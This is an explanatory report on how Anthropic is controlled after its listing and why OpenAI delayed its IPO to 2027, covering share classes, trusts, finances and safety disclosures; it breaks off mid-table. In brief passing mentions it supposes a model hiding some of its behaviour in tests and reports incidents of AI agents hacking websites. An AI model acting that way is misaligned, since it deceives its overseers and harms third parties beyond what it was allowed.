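Reviewers differed on how frank the prospectus was. Nolan suggests that its risk disclosures may be the wildest ever from a company going public, because they mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. These views are compatible, because Anthropic was much more open than an ordinary company but milder than its chief executive, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

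Anthropic addresses safety by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz interprets its position as being that it would slow the development of its most advanced models only if the rest of the industry did the same. That condition is understandable for a company that expects to lose if it falls behind, but it leaves investors exposed to risks that Anthropic considers serious. The company warned them that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

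## Anthropic: who controls the company after the listing

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November got a stake in its profits but almost no say over its decisions. The seven co-founders control most of the shareholder vote, and an independent trust chooses most of the directors.

### The structure before the listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and its charter states its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose, shareholders' returns and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law lets the directors decide how to strike that balance, so a great deal depends on who chooses them. In an ordinary company, the shareholders choose the directors.

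Anthropic gave part of that choice to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees introduced in 2023. The trustees own no Anthropic shares, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust holds Class T stock, which has no financial value but lets it elect directors. The number of directors it could elect grew over time and as Anthropic raised more money.

By October 2026 the Trust could fill four of the seven seats on the board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Holders of ordinary shares had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. One of the Trust's four seats was empty, and its three directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief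 executive of the drug company Novartis.

That vacancy left the Trust without a working majority. Jay Kreps left the board in May, a few weeks after Narasimhan joined, so the Trust had four directors for less than seven weeks. The board then had three Trust directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie under the charter. By early October, more than four months after Kreps left, the Trust had not named a replacement.

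Outsiders also could not read the Trust's rules. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the Trust had enormous influence over the company under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements four days later, among the 33 exhibits to its S-1. loops had called for the trust agreement to be made public, and the listing led Anthropic to publish it within three weeks.

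### Five classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. The table draws on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Rijo, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The "general vote" covers everything shareholders decide together, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose.

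| Class | Holder | Votes | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | No conversion into another class |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | Ends after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders in that company |
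| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | Holder loses it on joining a competitor |

Classes E, F and T carry no right to any of Anthropic's profits or assets.

The founders' share, Class F, always carries slightly more votes than all the Class A shares combined. If there were 10 billion Class A shares, Class F would have 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then sold another billion Class A shares, Class F would have 11.04 billion. The company can therefore keep raising money from the public without weakening the founders' control.

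The co-founders have more than 50.1% of the voting power, because each also owned about 240 million Class A shares before the IPO. Those shares make up roughly 9% of the fully diluted company and vote as part of the other 49.9%. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies that the charities cannot revoke. Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98% of his or her own shares and still have an equal say over the Class F vote.

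A majority of the co-founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and only then could public shareholders decide the result. For example, if three co-founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favour, the Class F votes also split 60% to 40% and the proposal passes.

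Once Class F has ended, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggering the terms slows a takeover. Even if Class T had also ended, a buyer with most of the Class A votes would need two annual meetings to win four of the seven seats. If an outsider got hold of the Class T share, which Anthropic has planned for, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

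Amazon, whose notes convert into about a tenth of the company, has agreed to a limit of 12%, and its Class N stock carries no general vote. If Amazon sells shares to an unrelated fund, they become Class A shares and gain votes, but those votes dilute only other Class A holders. Amazon and Google have more influence as suppliers and lenders than as shareholders. Google, for example, can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic meeting revenue targets.

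Class E matters mainly because its holders may be able to join the co-founders in overruling the Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The charter in force this October did not allow this, since it let Class T become ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the co-founders cannot overrule the Trust alone, but they can if the employees join them, even without support from outside investors.

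### Replacing a director, selling the company, delaying a model

Who can replace a director depends on the director's seat. The Trust can replace any of its own directors. The founders' votes decide the other seats, so the co-founders could vote Daniela Amodei off the board but not Hastings. Class A holders may vote against the founders' candidates, but Anthropic warns in the S-1 that they generally cannot affect the result "regardless of how they vote".

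The board appoints the chief executive. With all four of the Trust's seats filled, its directors could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei from that job even if every other director objected, though the founders' share would keep him on the board. At SpaceX, by contrast, nobody can remove Musk without the votes of his own class of stock. Anthropic's co-founders might respond to a dismissal by asking employees to help them overrule the Trust, and the employees would then decide the outcome.

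A sale of the whole company normally needs the approval of the board and then of the shareholders. If Anthropic's shares traded at $120 and a rival offered $150, the Trust's directors could block the sale. If they accepted the offer, the co-founders could still vote it down. Class A holders would gain $30 a share from the sale but could neither force it nor stop it. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director against the co-founders' wishes.

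The law also gives Anthropic's directors more room to refuse a sale. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must generally seek the best price when they sell it for cash. Because Anthropic is a PBC, its directors can weigh the price against the company's purpose, so they could turn down $150 from a buyer they expected to be careless with the technology. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to tell the Trust in advance if a majority of its shares would change hands, which gave the Trust time to act through its directors.

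Anthropic could drop its PBC status in much the same way as it would approve a sale, through a board decision followed by a shareholder vote. Delaware required a two-thirds vote until 2020. It now requires only a majority, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. While the co-founders control the shareholder vote, it is therefore a fairly weak safeguard against a change of purpose, and the Trust's directors are a stronger one.

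Shareholders never vote on whether to delay a profitable model. Executives decide when to release a model, and the board supervises them. If tests showed that a new model was hiding some of its behaviour and the executives still wanted to release it, the board could order a delay. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both Trust directors.

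The trustees themselves cannot give that order. Anthropic states in its S-1 that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Bilanz's account that the Trust can stop company decisions probably refers to what it can do through its directors. Anthropic also had to notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. A trustee who wants a delay has to persuade the directors or replace them, and replacing them could easily take longer than the launch.

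If instead the executives want to delay the model and investors object, the executives are in a very strong position. Shareholders in a Delaware company cannot give the board orders about its products, and Anthropic's public shareholders cannot replace the board either. They can sell their shares or sue. The structure is much better at protecting executives who want to delay a model than at protecting the public from a careless release, because stopping a release depends on a few directors acting in time.

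### Suing to enforce the mission

The listing made the stake shareholders need to sue the directors for neglecting their duty to balance profit and purpose much smaller. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute, shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need at least 2% of its shares to bring such a suit. Once it is listed, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

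At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic is worth $30 billion, 15,000 times as much as $2 million. At the IPO price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach $2 million, so 200 people with $10,000 each could sue together. SpaceX, by contrast, requires shareholders to hold at least 3% to sue on the company's behalf.

Such a suit is much harder to win than to start. Directors meet the balancing duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict. A board that listened to its safety staff for an hour and then released the model would probably pass this test. But a suit that survived its early stages could force Anthropic to hand over internal documents, and that alone might make directors more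 careful.

Only shareholders can bring these suits. Members of the public harmed by a model cannot use section 367, and the Trust's single share is not enough for it to sue on its own. A charity with $2 million of shares could claim that the directors had neglected safety, but a hedge fund could claim that they had neglected profit, and hedge funds have more money to spend on lawyers and more to gain.

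Delaware also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, and Anthropic has promised to do so annually. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to making sure everyone shares in AI's benefits, and closes with a commentary from the Trust. The company chose the goals and wrote the assessment, so the report is weak evidence of how well it is doing. It is more useful as a record that shareholders can later compare with what the company did.

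### A safety finding in the prospectus

Anthropic had to keep its prospectus up to date while it prepared to sell shares, including what it said about safety. Rijo notes that an amendment in early November added text on AI safety. In another amendment, on 10 November, the company told investors that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress.

The threshold applies whether Anthropic has observed the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything observed in current models.

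Five days earlier METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

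A private company that gets such a thing wrong in a voluntary safety report mostly risks embarrassment. In a prospectus, a false or misleading statement can make the company, its directors and its underwriters liable to people who bought the shares. American law gives listed companies some protection for honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but not in an IPO, so Anthropic had good reason to be precise about what it had observed and what it only expected.

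The disclosure was good news for investors because a company whose models speed up its own research may pull ahead of its rivals, and Anthropic's business plan depends on this. It was also a warning, because the same acceleration gives people less time to find out whether each new model is safe.

Securities law, however, only requires companies to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, so a prospectus may leave out dangers to other people that might cost Anthropic very little. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found especially informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. Investors learned that the company had met the threshold, but they could not check much of the evidence on how fast its research was accelerating.

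### Whether the mission can survive the listing

In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discuss what would make safety precautions last "even when in stark tension with profit". Anthropic aims to achieve this by separating control from ownership, but critics doubt that the people in control will put safety first.

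When Anthropic (2026) announced Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee in July, it described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds support his view. Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, Neil Buddy Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist. None of them built a career in AI safety, although Paul Christiano, a leading researcher in the field, was a trustee until 2024. The company directors appointed by the Trust also come from business and government.

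Trustees do not need to know how to train models to notice that executives are avoiding a question. Bernanke has experience of making decisions under pressure with poor information, and Stubbs spent years testing a surprising claim about the expansion of the universe. They could hire experts to help with technical questions. But a trustee who depends on experts may find it hard to override confident executives, particularly when the evidence is new and the experts disagree.

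The Trust's independence is also open to question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His seat was still empty in late October. Trustees who might later want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, though there was nothing improper about Cuéllar's move.

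Founder control is harder to judge. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the supervoting power was meant to help insulate the co-founders from pressure by outside shareholders. In the S-1, Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If a large fund demanded that Anthropic cut its safety research, the co-founders could ignore the demand. Without Class F, the fund and its allies could replace the directors whom the Trust does not choose, and the Amodeis might lose their seats.

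The same power is a danger if the co-founders themselves want to go faster. If the trustees wanted Anthropic to slow down without the rest of the industry, which the company seems unwilling to do, they would face opposition from the co-founders and possibly the employees. Founder control makes the mission safer from Wall Street but more dependent on seven people's judgement about competition.

At the closing price on 3 December, each of those seven people held shares worth about $29 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, but the rest would still be worth nearly $6 billion. Unlike the trustees, they would personally lose money if a delay hurt the share price, though this doesn't show that they would put money ahead of safety.

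Investors have shown little dislike of the arrangement. In 2025, 41% of American IPOs had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a PBC, but any such discount did not stop the IPO from pricing above its range. This evidence bears on safety only in that a structure investors accept costs the company less to keep.

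Class F and the Trust offer little protection against a falling share price. Quarterly results will soon show investors what delaying a model costs. If a three-month delay reduced revenue by 5%, the loss would be about $850 million at the third quarter's level. Shareholders could not vote anybody out, but many could sell. If that lowered the share price, Anthropic would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money, just as its payments for computing were growing. Weak revenue could also prevent Anthropic from receiving part of Google's $30 billion.

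Anthropic already faced much of this pressure as a private company, from investors who wanted growth, competitors with similar models, and long contracts for computing. The listing adds a share price that changes throughout the trading day and many more people watching it, including Anthropic's own staff.

Employees may be among the strongest defenders of the mission. Many joined because they worry about AI, and they see problems with a model long before any trustee does. But an employee with $5 million of Anthropic shares loses $500,000 on paper if delaying a model's release cuts the share price by 10%. If the co-founders ask employees to help overrule the Trust and release a model, employees will have their own savings to consider as well as safety when they vote.

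## OpenAI: from a planned trillion-dollar listing to a delay until 2027

In October 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO that could value it at up to $1 trillion. The company might file as early as the second half of 2026, although Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, had told associates that it was aiming to list in 2027. OpenAI's employees had recently sold shares at a $500 billion valuation, and by December the company was discussing a new funding round at $750 billion or more. That month Altman said he was "zero percent" excited to run a public company.

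### Revenue near plan, spending far above it

OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and hoped to triple it in 2026, according to 杨's *科技股拖累大盘，OpenAI或将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. It also expected to spend about $115 billion more than it took in from 2025 to 2029. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) gives newer projections, which the Financial Times and The Information reported on 1 December.

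| | Reported by January 2026 | Newest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in 2026 | about $39 billion | $35 billion |
| Cash burn | $115 billion over five years, or $23 billion a year on average | $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 |
| Computing | about $1.4 trillion of announced plans | more than $665 billion of commitments in July |

OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025, so the new projections bring the total to $93 billion by the end of 2027. To stay within the old forecast, it could burn only $22 billion in 2028 and 2029 together, about half of what it expects to burn in 2026.

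The computing figures are harder to compare. The July total, which Deutscher takes from The Information, counts chip and data centre commitments. The January figure may cover a different period and other kinds of agreement, so the table does not show that OpenAI halved its plans.

OpenAI's revenue grew slowly in the first half of 2026 and then very fast. The company was taking in $2 billion a month in March, and by the end of September its run-rate revenue was $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion a month. Deutscher describes this as a 77% rise over a year, but OpenAI told the Financial Times that its run rate had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter alone. OpenAI's account is more plausible, because a 77% rise to $50 billion implies a starting run rate of about $28 billion. That figure fits June 2026 well, but OpenAI can hardly have reached it by September 2025, when its revenue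 for the whole year was $13 billion.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the recovery began with the release of the GPT-5.6 Sol model in June. Much of the growth came from businesses. Friar said run-rate revenue from business customers rose 32% from June to July, compared with 20% for the company as a whole, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). In March OpenAI had expected businesses to supply half of its revenue by the end of the year. Brockman said they were already supplying most of it by early November, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). ChatGPT, meanwhile, had stayed at around 900 million weekly users, which surprised investors who had expected it to pass a billion easily.

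The Financial Times reported an operating loss of about $13.5 billion for the third quarter, including share-based pay. If monthly revenue rose steadily through the quarter, it came to about $10 billion, so OpenAI lost more than it took in. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million, about a twenty-fourth as much. (Anthropic's figure comes from its prospectus and OpenAI's from journalists' sources, who did not say how much of the loss was share-based pay.)

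OpenAI projects revenue of $105 billion for 2027, three times its estimate for 2026. That averages $8.75 billion a month, about twice the September level. The forecast isn't absurd for a company that had just grown by three-quarters in three months, but the projected cash burn of $40 billion presumably depends on meeting it.

### How much of the $122 billion was cash

On 31 March OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion in a new funding round, which valued the company at $852 billion including the new money. Some reports give the valuation for this round as $730 billion, which excludes that money.

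Three companies supplied most of the $122 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Their combined $110 billion matches the sum OpenAI had already announced on 27 February, according to investingLive (2026). The other investors, including dozens of funds and individuals who invested over $3 billion through their banks, therefore added about $12 billion. The round was much weaker evidence of broad demand than its size suggests, since Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to OpenAI.

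OpenAI could not spend all of the money, either. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, which leaves at most $87 billion free of this condition. In June, SoftBank still expected its total holding to reach about $65 billion by October, which suggests that it paid in stages. OpenAI also had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion.

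### From the filing to the September interview

In the spring, press reports described a disagreement between Altman and Friar over when to list. Friar seems to have been more cautious. In late 2025 she had said that OpenAI was not planning an IPO and was focusing on strengthening its finances. In April she declined to give a timeline, telling the Associated Press "I want us to be ready" in an interview carried by Fortune (2026). She did want access to the public markets, which she called "much bigger than the private markets". Altman had banks and lawyers working towards a listing in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 and was pressing them to find a way to reach a $1 trillion valuation.

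OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June in a short statement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote. It had not decided when to list and warned that it might be a while.

Less than three weeks later, on 25 June, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing until 2027, citing three people involved in the discussions. OpenAI's advisers had offered a choice between waiting until 2027 to list at a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner at a lower one, according to 金融界's *SpaceX IPO后股价动荡 OpenAI倾向于推迟至明年上市* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. Altman refused to consider a lower valuation. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI might wait because technology shares were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility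 Rattles Advisers* (2026).

Shares in companies that had been counting on an early listing fell on the news. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% and that those of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also slipped. OpenAI had not yet met with prospective IPO investors.

At a staff meeting in August, Friar said that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said that the $122 billion gave the company flexibility, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Friar had earlier been more cautious than Altman, but she now left open a listing before 2027, which he soon ruled out.

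In an interview with Fortune on 11 September, Sam Altman was asked when OpenAI would go public. "I would say not 2026," he answered, adding that the company had to work out "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

### The private round that replaced the listing

Within days, newspapers reported talks about another private funding round. Investors had offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). One person familiar with the talks said the money could let OpenAI delay the listing by another one or two quarters.

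OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Bloomberg reported that investors wired the company about $11 billion on 6 November, and a source confirmed the payment to Reuters.

On 1 December the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, reported that OpenAI had cut its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, given investors more time to commit, and moved its IPO to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the investors' side. One financial adviser said that none of his wealthy clients was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) gives the same targets, citing the Financial Times, and EconoTimes gives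 them without naming a source.

| Date | Valuation | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Employees sold shares |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | Investors committed $122 billion |
| June 2026 | $1 trillion | Altman's minimum for an IPO |
| September 2026 | $1.2 trillion | Investors' offer |
| September 2026 | at least $1.5 trillion | OpenAI's own view |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Investors paid $11 billion |

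The revised valuation is only 4% above what investors first offered. It is also 47% above the March valuation, so OpenAI was struggling to raise money at a much higher price than before, and might have filled the round easily at a lower one.

By then, investors could also buy Anthropic's shares. A $1.25 trillion valuation priced OpenAI at $25 for each dollar of run-rate revenue, while Anthropic's IPO price worked out at about $18.50. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because Anthropic's revenue figure is gross and OpenAI's $50 billion is net. Anthropic also had far smaller operating losses, and investors could sell its shares on any trading day. The Financial Times also thought that Anthropic's IPO valuation, which was lower than investors had first expected, had made things harder for OpenAI. That pressure may have eased since, because Anthropic's shares climbed well above their IPO price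 in the days around the report.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI gave the first explanation in its June statement, where it said that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". This was four days before SpaceX's shares began trading, so OpenAI cannot have invented the reason to excuse a delay caused by SpaceX. But it did not say which things it meant, which makes its explanation nearly impossible to test. Acquisitions may be one of them, since OpenAI has spent billions on startups and another private round could pay for more. A private company also does not have to publish a quarterly loss, even one of $13.5 billion. OpenAI's executives have an interest in this explanation because it makes the delay look voluntary.

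The fall in SpaceX's share price better explains what changed in June. The shares had dropped from a high of more than $200 to $153 in about a week, and OpenAI's advisers warned that individual investors might show little enthusiasm for OpenAI's shares. If these advisers were OpenAI's bankers, the warning put their own fees at risk, which makes it more credible, although they would also have wanted to avoid running a failed IPO.

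But SpaceX had raised all the money it wanted, and at $153 a share, investors who had bought in its IPO were still up 13%. A bad fortnight in June also can't explain why OpenAI stayed out of the market for the rest of the year. Anthropic went ahead in November, after technology shares had fallen for weeks, and priced its shares above its range.

The weak market mattered because Altman would not accept less than $1 trillion. OpenAI's shares had changed hands privately at a valuation of around $880 billion in April, according to The Paypers, so he was asking for about 14% more. He had some reason to hold out, because investors who had bought in March at $852 billion would have been angry about an IPO below that price, and a higher valuation would let OpenAI raise the same sum with fewer new shares. But the difference in shares would have been modest, since to raise $60 billion OpenAI would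 have had to sell 6% of the company at $1 trillion, or 6.7% at $900 billion.

Altman's minimum explains the June decision well, but not the one in September, when he still ruled out 2026 even though investors were offering $1.2 trillion. Either his minimum had risen along with OpenAI's view of its own value, or something else was delaying the listing.

OpenAI's finances were probably one obstacle. An IPO in the autumn would have required it to publish accounts for the first half of 2026, when its growth had slowed and its losses were widening. Those accounts would have appeared beside Anthropic's, which showed higher revenue and an operating profit in the second quarter. By waiting until 2027, OpenAI can show investors a much stronger second half. Nobody at the company has given this as a reason, but Brockman said in November that he expected OpenAI to be ready for an IPO in 2027, which implies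 that it wasn't ready in 2026. Investors also wanted a clearer view of its finances, and a run of executive departures had made some of them nervous.

Friar had been preparing for such scrutiny, and said in April that OpenAI was already measuring its revenue as a listed company must. A chief financial officer has a personal reason not to hurry, because she signs the S-1 and investors can sue her if its accounts are wrong. Altman would also have to sign it.

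Altman himself gave safety as the reason for the delay, and the concern had a basis in recent events. In the week of his interview, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about the whole industry, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked websites. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work. In the interview he said the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". A company that might have to pause its main product has good reason not to take on millions of new shareholders first.

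The dates suggest that safety was not the main cause of the delay. OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, eleven weeks before Altman gave this reason, and the accounts of those discussions are about price and demand. Anthropic listed two months later despite the same public alarm, even though its chief executive was calling for slower AI development. OpenAI's private investors have already put in more than $180 billion, and *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Altman said he would have no problem standing up to them if he needed to stop development. If so, it is less clear why public shareholders would be a greater obstacle.

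Altman also gains from this account, because delaying an IPO for humanity's sake is more flattering than delaying it for lack of buyers. Garfinkle finds the safety fears "deeply valid" but wonders whether an apocalyptic future is easier to talk about than present concerns.

Most likely, the price Altman wanted and a nervous market led OpenAI to give up its 2026 plan in June, and its weak first half discouraged it from reviving the plan. Safety concerns may well explain how firmly he ruled out 2026 in September. The delay is also less dramatic than it looks, because Friar had been giving associates 2027 as the date before any of this happened.

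### How long private money can last

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, or $3.75 billion a month. The table shows how long each source of money would last at that rate.

| Source of money | Amount | Months of cash burn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March round, without Amazon's conditional part | $87 billion | 23 |
| Autumn round, received by early November | $11 billion | 3 |
| Autumn round, still to be raised | $9 billion | 2 |
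| Credit line | $4.7 billion | 1 |
| Amazon's conditional part | $35 billion | 9 |

The first two rows add up to $98 billion, and OpenAI expects to burn $85 billion over 2026 and 2027. It can therefore run on private money until the end of 2027 without a listing, provided that SoftBank and the others pay everything they committed and OpenAI meets its forecasts. OpenAI also had some cash at the start of 2026, but has not published how much.

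The margin is thin for a company of this size. If revenue in 2027 were $85 billion instead of $105 billion and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $60 billion that year, and the $98 billion would run out around November. With the rest of the autumn round, the money would last only until early 2028. OpenAI may also borrow, but lenders would probably charge a company with such losses high interest.

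If OpenAI listed by the end of June 2027, it would still have time to choose when to do so. By its own projections, it would have about $33 billion of the $98 billion left by then, enough for ten months. Waiting much longer would weaken its position, because investors could see that it needed their money soon.

OpenAI also has a reason to list that neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had. An IPO would release Amazon's $35 billion, which is more than OpenAI tried to raise privately in September. If OpenAI also sold new shares equal to 6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would receive another $75 billion. The combined $110 billion would cover almost three years of cash burn at the rate it expects for 2027.

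## OpenAI: how nonprofit control would work in a listed company

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so if the company lists in 2027, the people who buy its shares will not choose them. One of the Foundation's committees can also stop the release of a model. The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

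### Why the old structure stood in the way of a listing

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and would receive any profit above the caps set on investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in.

Capped stakes are hard to trade on an exchange. Suppose a fund's stake is worth $15 million and can never return more than $20 million. Anyone who buys it at that price can gain at most a third, however well OpenAI does, but can still lose everything. Later investors had different caps, so OpenAI also had no single kind of share that could trade at one price.

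The nonprofit's control was another obstacle. Directors had to put the mission ahead of investors' returns in every decision, and OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the change. Investors could therefore have lost their claim on the company's most valuable product. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman without consulting investors, then took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to make both decisions without investors, but that power was of limited use against its own employees.

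In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and leave it to do charitable work in health, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, objected. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A revised plan, which the attorneys general accepted, took effect on 28 October 2025.

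### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

The for-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the capped stakes became ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* shows how ownership was divided at the time, when the company was worth about $500 billion.

| Holder | Stake | Approximate value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
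| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and had reportedly been entitled to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. Under the new deal it kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but lost its exclusive right to supply cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the caps. In return it got its 26% stake and a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. The price would have to grow by about 17% a year to reach that level. Outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI has not published the old caps or the warrant's full terms.

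A tax filing valued the Foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, probably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. The total made the Foundation the largest US charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times.

The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N stock, not from this wealth. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the charter authorised 17,870,000,001 common shares, so the Class N stock is probably a single share. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it generally carries no votes.) Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the holder of OpenAI's Class N stock has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The holder must approve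 any sale of the company, any change to its mission, and any new shares that can vote for directors, except some Class B stock.

The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. On everything else they balance the two, like the directors of other PBCs. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, a direct power that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lacks. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

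### What selling shares to the public would change

The Foundation's 26% stake has already shrunk. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that it fell to 22.3% if all $122 billion of the March round bought new shares. An IPO would reduce it further.

Suppose OpenAI has 1,000 million shares, of which the Foundation owns 223 million, and OpenAI sells the public 50 million new ones at a price that values the existing shares at $1.25 trillion.

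| | Before the IPO | After the IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
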